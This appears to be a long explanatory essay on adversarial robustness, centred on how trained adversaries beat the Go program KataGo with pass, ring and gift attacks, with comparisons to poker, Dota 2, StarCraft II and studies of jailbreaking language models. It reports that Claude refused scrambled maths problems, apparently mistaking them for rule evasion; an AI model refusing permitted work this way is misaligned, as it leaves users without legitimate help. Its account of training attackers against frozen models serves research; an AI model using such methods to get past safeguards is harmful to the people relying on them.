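Mathematics problems are easy to alter, so researchers have often tested language models on altered versions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) traces the practice back to SVAMP, a set of altered word problems from 2021, and describes large drops in scores when a 2024 study varied the questions of a popular competition-level test. Also in 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school word problems, for example that some of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Some models made mistakes such as subtracting the small kiwis, and their scores fell by as much as 65%. Jia and Liang had used much the same trick seven years earlier.

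According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), researchers who controlled for contamination attributed part of these drops to memorised questions. Scores also fell outside mathematics. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites drops of more than 25% for GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, two leading models of their day, when researchers altered test questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them.

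Some drops are weak evidence about robustness because the new questions are harder. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from two American school mathematics contests, the AMC and the more difficult AIME, to make them harder. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% relative to the original scores, and generally by less for proprietary models. One open model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, fell from 26.7% to 10% on the AIME problems, but the test had only 30 problems, so this was a drop from eight correct answers to three. The results also don't show how much of the fall came from the greater difficulty and how much from the unfamiliar wording.

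In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) avoided this by scrambling only the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and leaving the mathematics unchanged. They altered the text in 13 ways. For example, one version reversed the order of the words, another ran the letters back and forth across a grid, and a third alternated the words of two problems. When a version needed decoding, the models received the rule for it.

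| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% (mostly refusals) |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Claude's score dropped because it declined to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Declining leaves the user without a solution, but it isn't evidence of weak mathematics. The averages also combine very different results for different text layouts. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text wound through the grid in rows, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

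The drops have very probably shrunk for the strongest models in mathematics. Their accuracy fell by 3% or 8%, compared with 25% or more for models from two or three years earlier, though the tests were different and the figures are not strictly comparable. The smaller open models still lose about half their accuracy.

However, scrambling the text can't rule out contamination, because the answers stay the same and a model that unscrambles and recognises a problem can still answer from memory. New problems are a better check, and current systems have passed it too. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems were new when AI systems reached gold-medal scores on them, and the open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had no published solutions.

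The evidence outside mathematics is more mixed. Volkov and colleagues compared how well models recognise ordinary photographs with how well they recognise toys, drawings and other imitations of the same objects. EfficientNetV2, a program trained on ImageNet, scored 9.8 percentage points lower on the imitations than on single-category images overall, while GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points lower. EfficientNetV2 was still slightly more accurate on the imitations, at 79% against 76%, because it was much more accurate on single-category images overall.

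Chess allows an especially strict test because some changes to a position don't affect its value. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate positions without pawns, and then the same positions with the board rotated by 180 degrees, which should not change the evaluation. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of 500 pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, in many cases wrongly claiming that one side had two kings. Yet when the researchers described ordinary positions in words instead of the standard notation, GPT-5.1's two evaluations agreed to within the same margin 97.4% of the time.

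These results probably understate what current models can do. The positions were highly artificial, the models date from 2025, and five of the six answered without first reasoning step by step. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did reason and still failed the rotation test, though it sometimes ran out of room before giving an answer. Conventional chess programs have had a milder form of the same problem. Hu and colleagues note that Stockfish, one of the strongest, gave different values to equivalent positions when it searched only a few moves ahead, but became much more consistent when it searched deeper.

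## Average and worst-case play: how Go programs were beaten

Deeper search made Stockfish more consistent, but searching far beyond human ability did not protect the Go program KataGo from unexpected defeats. Researchers showed this in late 2022 by training a program solely to beat KataGo.

### Exploitability and self-play

For a program with a fixed strategy π, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the formula for exploitability is

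exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays strategy σ against π, and the maximum is taken over every strategy the opponent could choose. v is the opponent's average payoff if both sides play perfectly. The result can't be negative, because the opponent could play perfectly and earn at least v. It is zero only if no opponent can average more than v against π.

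If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players draw lots for colours, then v is 0. An opponent who wins a share w of the games gains w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, so a program that some opponent can beat every time has an exploitability of 1.

There is a mathematical reason to expect self-play to lower this number. In 1951, George Brown described a procedure in which each player plays the best reply to the average of everything the other has played so far. In games of this kind, the averages approach a strategy that nobody can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player keeps playing rock, the other switches to paper, the first then switches to scissors, and in the long run each player's average approaches a third of each move.

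Real training falls short of this ideal. A Go program makes small adjustments to its networks after the games it happens to play, mostly against its current self, rather than finding the best possible reply. If neither copy ever creates a certain kind of position, training doesn't correct the program's evaluation of it, however many games they play. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the easy exploits from KataGo. They knew some weakness had to remain, because no computer can play perfectly on a full-size board, but they didn't know how hard it would be to find.

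### How the adversary learned

The attacking program, which Wang and colleagues call the adversary, could only place stones or pass, like any player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly, and KataGo did not learn during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

The researchers trained the adversary using KataGo's method with a few changes. In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

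The researchers also changed the search. KataGo's search models the opponent as playing like KataGo, but the adversary has to predict KataGo's actual replies, which may be mistakes. So wherever it was KataGo's turn in the search tree, the adversary's search took a move from KataGo's policy network instead of looking for a good one. Suppose a trap works only if KataGo leaves a threat unanswered. An ordinary search would choose a sensible reply for KataGo and reject the trap, while this search would find that KataGo leaves the threat unanswered and continue exploring the trap.

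This shortcut treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of those points, but that multiplies the computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. The researchers mostly used the shortcut.

The adversary started from random weights, and a beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. KataGo's design helped because it also trains the network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end, and even a lost game contains that information. The researchers also used a curriculum. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had published networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary began against a weak early one and moved on whenever it won more than half of its games. In the longer of the two training runs, it eventually faced the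 strongest network without search, then the same network with 2 visits, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. For most of those later stages, it had to win 75% of its games to move on.

### The pass attack

The first exploit the adversary found relied on how Go games are scored. A game ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not have saved them, and remove them before counting. Programs playing each other use rules that skip this step. Nearly all stones stay on the board and count, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

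The adversary enclosed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was so dominant that a human player would have considered the stones dead. KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo got no points for the empty areas that those stones touched.

Against KataGo without search, this worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, which was 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated after its last move that it was ahead by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

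Under human rules KataGo would have won these games, so the result can look like a quibble about scoring. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and Wang and colleagues had set it to play by them and switched off its options for human-style play. It was a real mistake, though a shallow one. With 16 visits, KataGo won more than nine games in ten even when the adversary used the more accurate search. A short piece of code that forbade passing while a move could still change the result stopped the attack completely. (The patch created a small weakness of its own, because in some positions whoever moves first loses stones, and passing is correct.)

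### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this one won without any help from the scoring rules.

Stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it, so a group with few liberties is in danger. A group is safe for good if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

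In a typical game the researchers analysed, the adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, a group that was dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly placed stones around the outside, while KataGo's surrounding stones joined up into a ring with the adversary's stones on both sides. KataGo mostly played elsewhere. It could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until move 189, but it failed to do so and lost both the ring and the game.

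An amateur would notice that the ring was running out of liberties and that the stones inside it had even fewer, so capturing the inner stones would save the ring. The researchers write that someone who had played for a few months or less might find a saving move. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

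The adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, far more than it needs to be superhuman. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. With 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games (95% interval about 58% to 84%). The adversary used only 600 visits.

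Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Much of the compute went to running KataGo's long searches. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

More search helped KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which it had made the losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search further. At 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But after the adversary had trained against deeper searches, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

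### Who beats whom

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that were superhuman at the settings used. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur player, did far better with the same idea. He studied the adversary's games and then, playing without a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He won even after giving the KGS program a head start of nine stones, whereas Shin Jin-seo took two stones for himself in 2026. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness can't be a quirk of one network's weights, because a person learned the trick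 from game records and used it on programs that the adversary never trained against.

The adversary is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. A co-author who was new to the game also beat it. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Winning at Go is therefore non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

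Elo ratings have no way to represent such a circle. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Add KataGo's own lead of more than 600 points over the best human, and the best human should win less than one game in a thousand against the adversary. In reality, a novice can win. (KataGo's estimated lead rests on the same kind of addition, which is more trustworthy among players who have all learned to play well in general.)

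Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. The adversary isn't an ordinary strong player, so their claim may still be true of players who are.

At least one other program in KataGo's family has this kind of problem. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody had tested that copy against people, and estimates of its strength range from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. AlphaZero was therefore clearly exploitable at 800 visits, but it may not have been superhuman.

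### Three attempts at a defence

Go should be a good game for building a robust program, because opponents can only make legal moves and the programs already play far better than people. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They wanted a program that never makes a game-losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably without a great deal of computation.

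Wu had already tried the most direct remedy, training KataGo on examples of the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from handwritten positions with a ring attack under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found new variants. By May 2023, this training had stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days against the hardened networks. It again won with rings, taking 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

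After a full year of this training, the December 2023 network still lost 65% of games to another adversary at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to the training too. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that built bigger, oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This adversary's total training was 9% of KataGo's.

Researchers also trained an early version of the adversary, from before it had discovered rings, against the December 2023 network. It found a new attack, called the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier position, which Go's superko rule forbids so that games can't go on forever. As a result, an adversary group that had seemed dead comes back to life. A human player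 would not offer the stones. Training the adversary took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

Training on known attacks covers only the attacks already found, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. With 16 visits or more, KataGo could usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the last adversary beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, after training with 26% as much compute as the defender. All nine rounds produced ring attacks that differed in the size of the ring and the shape of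 the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender.

The researchers also trained an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits using only 5% of the defender's computing, but it won just 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The original version beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

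The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines a point on the board with its neighbours. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on large groups. A vision transformer can compare any part of the board directly with any other. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch for 563 GPU days. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

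The original adversary had never trained against the transformer program but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After roughly 410 more GPU days of training, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

| Program under attack | Its visits | Attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
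| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | ring | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | ring | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | ring, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
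| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | ring, last adversary | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | ring | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from, which is why the figure for the transformer is so high. The original attack is listed at 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's own training.

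### Did attacks become more expensive?

The defenses made attacks harder, at least against programs that search a lot. In 2022, an adversary trained for 1,206 GPU days won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After KataGo had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training, a new adversary trained for 1,401 GPU days won 4% at that setting. The adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network was trained for 4,476 GPU days.

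But KataGo's own training had grown in the meantime, from about 21,700 GPU days to 33,500. As a share of the defender's computing, the computing needed for a ring attack rose only from 10% to 13%, and it fell to 9% for the May 2024 network. When KataGo searched little, the nine rounds didn't slow the attacker down. After 500 GPU days, the new adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, faster progress than the original adversary had made against the undefended KataGo.

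Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help most. A defender in the real world could also keep learning while under attack, unlike the frozen programs in these experiments.

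### Why rings?

Wu gives his explanation in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026. He says rings are very rare in self-play, so the network has trained on few of them, and the rules of thumb it learned from ordinary groups fail on rings.

Wu gives an example involving eyes. An eye is reliable only if the stones around it are connected. Otherwise, the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill in the eye. Players check the four diagonal points around the eye, and if the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false. But in a ring, the stones may be connected the long way round, so two eyes that both look false can be real and keep the group alive. This shape is called a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but Wu says they usually understand it quickly once somebody explains it, while a network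 seems to need many examples.

In this example, the rule of thumb makes a living ring look dead, while the attack relies on KataGo treating a doomed ring as safe. The example therefore illustrates how local rules can fail on rings, but it doesn't show exactly what the network gets wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal signals for a ring and for a nearly identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The signals differed sharply in a few places in layer 26, but not in the layer before. Training on ring positions had altered the signals in the same places. These results help locate the misjudgement within the network but do not explain why it occurs.

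The experiments rule out some other explanations. The code that prevented early passing didn't cause the weakness, since the adversary did slightly better without it. Ring positions aren't simply beyond what a neural network can learn, because KataGo got much better at them with practice. The convolutional design can't be the whole cause, since the vision transformer also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer could handle ring positions, and they mention another team's hybrid of the two designs that was more robust on these positions but still vulnerable.

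That leaves self-play as the most likely cause. A program that trains only against itself gets little practice in positions it tends to avoid. But the weakness could also lie in deep learning more generally, and these experiments can't separate the two because every program in them learned by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of annotated games, gives another sign that self-play leaves gaps. It describes the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that was a known weakness of earlier programs. KataGo had learned the opening from hand-made positions. The vision transformer had not been trained on such positions, and it appeared to share the earlier programs' weakness when a professional played the opening against it.

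Other training methods may leave fewer weaknesses. AlphaStar trained against a league of different opponents, and DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, used a method designed to produce unexploitable play. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods like DeepNash's might find ring attacks without help and remove the weakness during training, but they did not test this.

### KataGo since 2024

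The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Its update log lists a larger type of network from that same month and two stronger ones from March and April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo has also released transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

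Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still calls the problem unsolved. Fights between groups vary in so many ways, such as the number of liberties, the size of the eyes and how many groups are involved, that hand-made examples can't cover every combination.

Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks. Their higher ratings are weak evidence of how they would do against one, because those ratings come from games between KataGo networks. A new attack would probably succeed, since researchers found one that worked against every version they tried up to May 2024. It would probably need more computing than the first attack, but nobody has measured how much more.

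## What an exploitable weakness proves about other systems

KataGo's defeats matter to people who never play Go because of an argument about AI in general:

1. On average, KataGo plays far better than any human.
2. It still loses to play that an amateur could answer.
3. Go was a favourable place for robustness. The rules allow few moves, training comes with a built-in opponent, and the program's margin over people is large.
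4. So frontier models, which accept almost any text or image, will have weaknesses of this kind too.

Tseng and colleagues make a similar argument but word the conclusion more carefully. They write that if researchers can't make strongly superhuman programs robust in Go, robustness in open-ended uses will likely be even harder to achieve. Another reason to expect robustness in Go, they add, is that resisting attacks doesn't conflict in principle with playing well, whereas training an image classifier to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

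### Superhuman and beatable

The first two premises can look contradictory. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from early 2023, resolves this by rejecting the first. It argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that a win counts wherever that knowledge came from. Someone who used a computer to find a weakness in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening, and then won with it, would have beaten Carlsen. By the same reasoning, strong amateurs who have studied the ring attack really do beat the best Go programs.

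An exploitable weakness in KataGo doesn't prove that it is a weaker player than people thought. Average-case performance and exploitability are different quantities, and researchers have measured both in poker.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs for a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker championship were nearly equal, with no match between them decided by more than 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the game's two compulsory bets). Lisý and Bowling then built an opponent that could look up how a program would play any hand. After each of the program's bets, the opponent calculated how likely the program was to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of cards. It then chose the bet with the best expected result,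 on the crude assumption that nobody would bet again.

This opponent won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from each of the four competition programs it faced. A player who folds every hand loses only the compulsory bets, which average 0.75 big blinds per hand. Some of the best poker programs in the world would therefore have lost less to this opponent by folding every hand. Match results also didn't correctly rank the programs by how easy they were to exploit, because the 2016 runner-up had beaten the third-placed program but was easier to exploit.

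A program can also be hard to exploit but win much less than it could against a weak opponent. *Approximate exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2020) describes a program for a very small poker game that plays almost perfectly, so hardly any opponent can gain from it. Against a weak player, it won only 30% of what an opponent specialised in beating that player could have won.

KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play Go in ordinary ways, but it loses to people who know how to exploit its weakness with rings of stones, so claims about its strength need to specify the opponents.

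### Practising against a frozen copy

Another reply to the essay was that the attack was unfair, because no human player has ever faced an opponent who had practised against a frozen copy of them, as the ring adversary did with KataGo. With a copy of Carlsen and millions of attempts, a computer might find an equally embarrassing weakness. The essayist doubted this and expected the search to find only flaws that another very strong player could use. Both views are guesses, because nobody can run the experiment.

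There is better evidence that people recover after losing. Shin recovered against KataGo in 2026, as Komincz did against AlphaStar in his live game. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Komincz had found a way to exploit a blatant failure in how the program managed its units. KataGo doesn't learn between games, so a trick that works against it once can keep working.

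The objection weakens the comparison with people, who may have hidden flaws that nobody has had the means to find. But it gives no reason to worry less about AI products, because people who attack them have much the same advantage as the ring adversary. A company usually serves the same model to many users until the next update, and anyone can download an open model and run it as often as they like.

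### Cards, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

If KataGo were the only strong program with a weakness like this, it would be rash to generalise from it.

The closest comparison between evenly matched systems comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) built an agent that imitates existing programs but also searches, using a sample of the hands and decks its opponent might have. One version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of both.

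The attacker eventually won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL. Against the searching agent it won 61.9% or 69.3%, depending on how many possible situations the agent sampled. On the scale from 0 to 1 used for Go, ByteRL's exploitability is at least 0.80, while the lower bounds for the searching agent are only 0.24 and 0.39. Part of this difference may come from the set-up, because the searching agent knew its opponent's deck when it faced the attacker but not in the even match. Still, a gap this large between evenly matched programs shows that a head-to-head record is a poor guide to exploitability.

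In August 2017, OpenAI's program for one-on-one games of Dota 2 beat several top professionals, including Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. Visitors to an event then played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player got dozens of the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map until the program's tower fell. OpenAI explained that the program could still fail in situations very different from those it had encountered. OpenAI expected that more training could fix these particular weaknesses, but thought the five-player game would need a system that could handle situations it had never encountered.

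Before opening its five-player program, OpenAI Five, to the public in April 2019, OpenAI wrote that it didn't know how exploitable the program was. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days, counting games that the humans abandoned as wins. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that 29 teams won 42 games between them, and that one team won ten. At the average rate, a team would need about 1,700 games to win ten, so luck doesn't explain that team's wins.

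But the teams that beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program may have won through ordinary skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that 63% of the players who beat the program held the game's highest rank. An amateur trick like the ring attack would have let much weaker players win. The teams also had the advantage of being able to adapt from game to game. The program could not, because OpenAI had switched off its learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports.

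Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots suffer from, and that this gave OpenAI more confidence that it could make future systems robust. This reverses the argument from Go by treating the lack of a known exploit in one system as evidence that others can be made robust, but the search for exploits was weak. People had played against programs in KataGo's family for years before a computer search found the ring attack. The public played OpenAI Five for four days, and nobody appears to have trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

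DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of AlphaStar's training. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league with three main agents, one for each race in the game, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and the other six looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Copies of the exploiters joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to learn to counter them. DeepMind also reset exploiters to their starting point from time to time, which encouraged them to find new strategies.

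In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. It had a much larger effect on exploitability, which Vinyals and colleagues measured by how well one whole league does against another when each side uses its best mix of agents. That score rose from 6% to 62%. The researchers also compared pure self-play with training that included games against past versions. The two methods produced almost equally strong agents, rated 1,519 and 1,540, but the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average against its toughest past version, while the other agent won about 70% against its own.

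AlphaStar's exploiters didn't find all of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that a later team trained exploiters much better at spotting weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's high rank on the public server didn't test its exploitability, because it played under anonymous accounts and few opponents could study it. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), Komincz says that he could still see some of the final version's weaknesses.

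These cases make KataGo look fairly typical. Researchers who trained or built an opponent to beat one particular program usually succeeded, though failed attacks are less likely to be published. The size of the weakness varied widely with how developers had built and trained the program.

### Was Go a favourable case?

The premise that Go favours robustness is the easiest to dispute, because KataGo's training was unusually narrow. Wu, replying to the essay, estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Such a position appears in professional play every few years and is usually reported in the Go news. Language models learn from text by a huge number of people on every subject, so they may have fewer such gaps.

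AlphaStar's results support part of this objection, since more varied opponents made the league much harder to exploit. But varied data doesn't remove the problem. Image classifiers learn from photographs taken by many different people, not by self-play, and changes too small for a person to notice still fool them. The poker programs had a different flaw. Their developers treated similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve, and the programs played that simplified game nearly perfectly. This shortcut caused most of their losses in the real game.

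In all these cases the attacker found inputs that the training or the design had neglected. Language models have been trained on far more kinds of input than KataGo has, but users can also give them far more kinds than a Go board allows. We would have to test language models, not Go programs, to find out which of these matters more.

Some real uses of AI may be easier to protect than a game of Go. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each turn, but can combine choices over a hundred turns or more, and a single blunder may decide the game. KataGo can't ask for help, while a language model can ask what the user meant or hand a case to a person. The company running the language model can also block users who seem to be attacking it.

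### Robustness, model size and reasoning time

Researchers have also attacked image and language models directly, so the evidence does not come from games alone. In an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) write that people have found attacks on all the top language models. The argument's conclusion was therefore already true of the models of that time. It is still an open question whether larger models or longer reasoning will remove the weaknesses.

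For images, making classifiers larger has helped when developers also trained them on attacks. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on about five billion examples. It correctly labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When an attacker could shift each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, it still got 71% right, more than ten percentage points better than earlier programs. That is considerable progress, but the attack still lowered its accuracy by 13 points, using changes that would hardly affect a person's ability to recognise the picture.

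For language models, size alone has helped less. Zaremba and colleagues cite a finding that larger models without special training are modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares how much computing attackers and defenders need. In one experiment on spam detection, the researchers calculated how much computing an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size studied, when the defender doubled the computing used for training against attacks, the attacker needed more computing, but less than twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, who might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

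Reasoning time is the more promising of the two. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer and can spend longer on them, much as KataGo can search more positions. Zaremba and colleagues varied the reasoning time of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On many tasks with unambiguous rules, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

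The results with human attackers were less dramatic. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. The average number of attempts they needed rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest, but they still succeeded at every level. Where the rules were ambiguous, more reasoning sometimes made no difference.

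In a later study, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) report that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but that longer reasoning makes them less robust if attackers can see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, so models that are already fairly robust gain the most.

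KataGo's results fit this pattern. Extra search gave the original network little protection against rings. Once the network had been through nine rounds of training against attacks, extra search helped much more, at least against a newly trained adversary.

These studies tested language models from 2025 or earlier, so their numbers aren't estimates for the frontier models of late 2026. They suggest that training on attacks and allowing more time to reason both improve robustness, but that neither had closed the gap by then.

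### The conclusion that survives

KataGo's weakness doesn't prove that every frontier model has a similar one. Frontier models learn differently from KataGo, and not every system is highly exploitable. Lisý and Bowling note that the program Cepheus essentially solved a simpler form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which leaves an opponent almost nothing to exploit. Solving it took more than 900 years of processor time for a game with about 10^14 decision points, compared with more than 10^160 for the version with free betting. Nobody can use this method to solve the tasks that people give to language models.

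The Go results show that such weaknesses don't necessarily disappear once a system is good enough. KataGo was far stronger than the best human, yet it lost to a trick that a novice could have countered. Better average play may come with better worst-case play, as it did in AlphaStar's league, but someone has to check whether it does. If a new model beats every expert at some task, that alone is weak evidence of how it would do against someone trying to make it fail.

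A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is robust when the attackers tried harder. Four days of public games were a real test of OpenAI Five, but a much weaker one than the months of computing that went into beating KataGo. The effort put into testing a frontier model should be compared with the effort real attackers would make, which depends on what they could gain.

An exploitable weakness matters only where somebody can choose the inputs and profit from a failure. People try to get fraudulent payments past screening models every day, but a correct mathematical proof is still correct even if someone could have tricked the model that wrote it.

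## Watson after Jeopardy!: from a quiz show to cancer care

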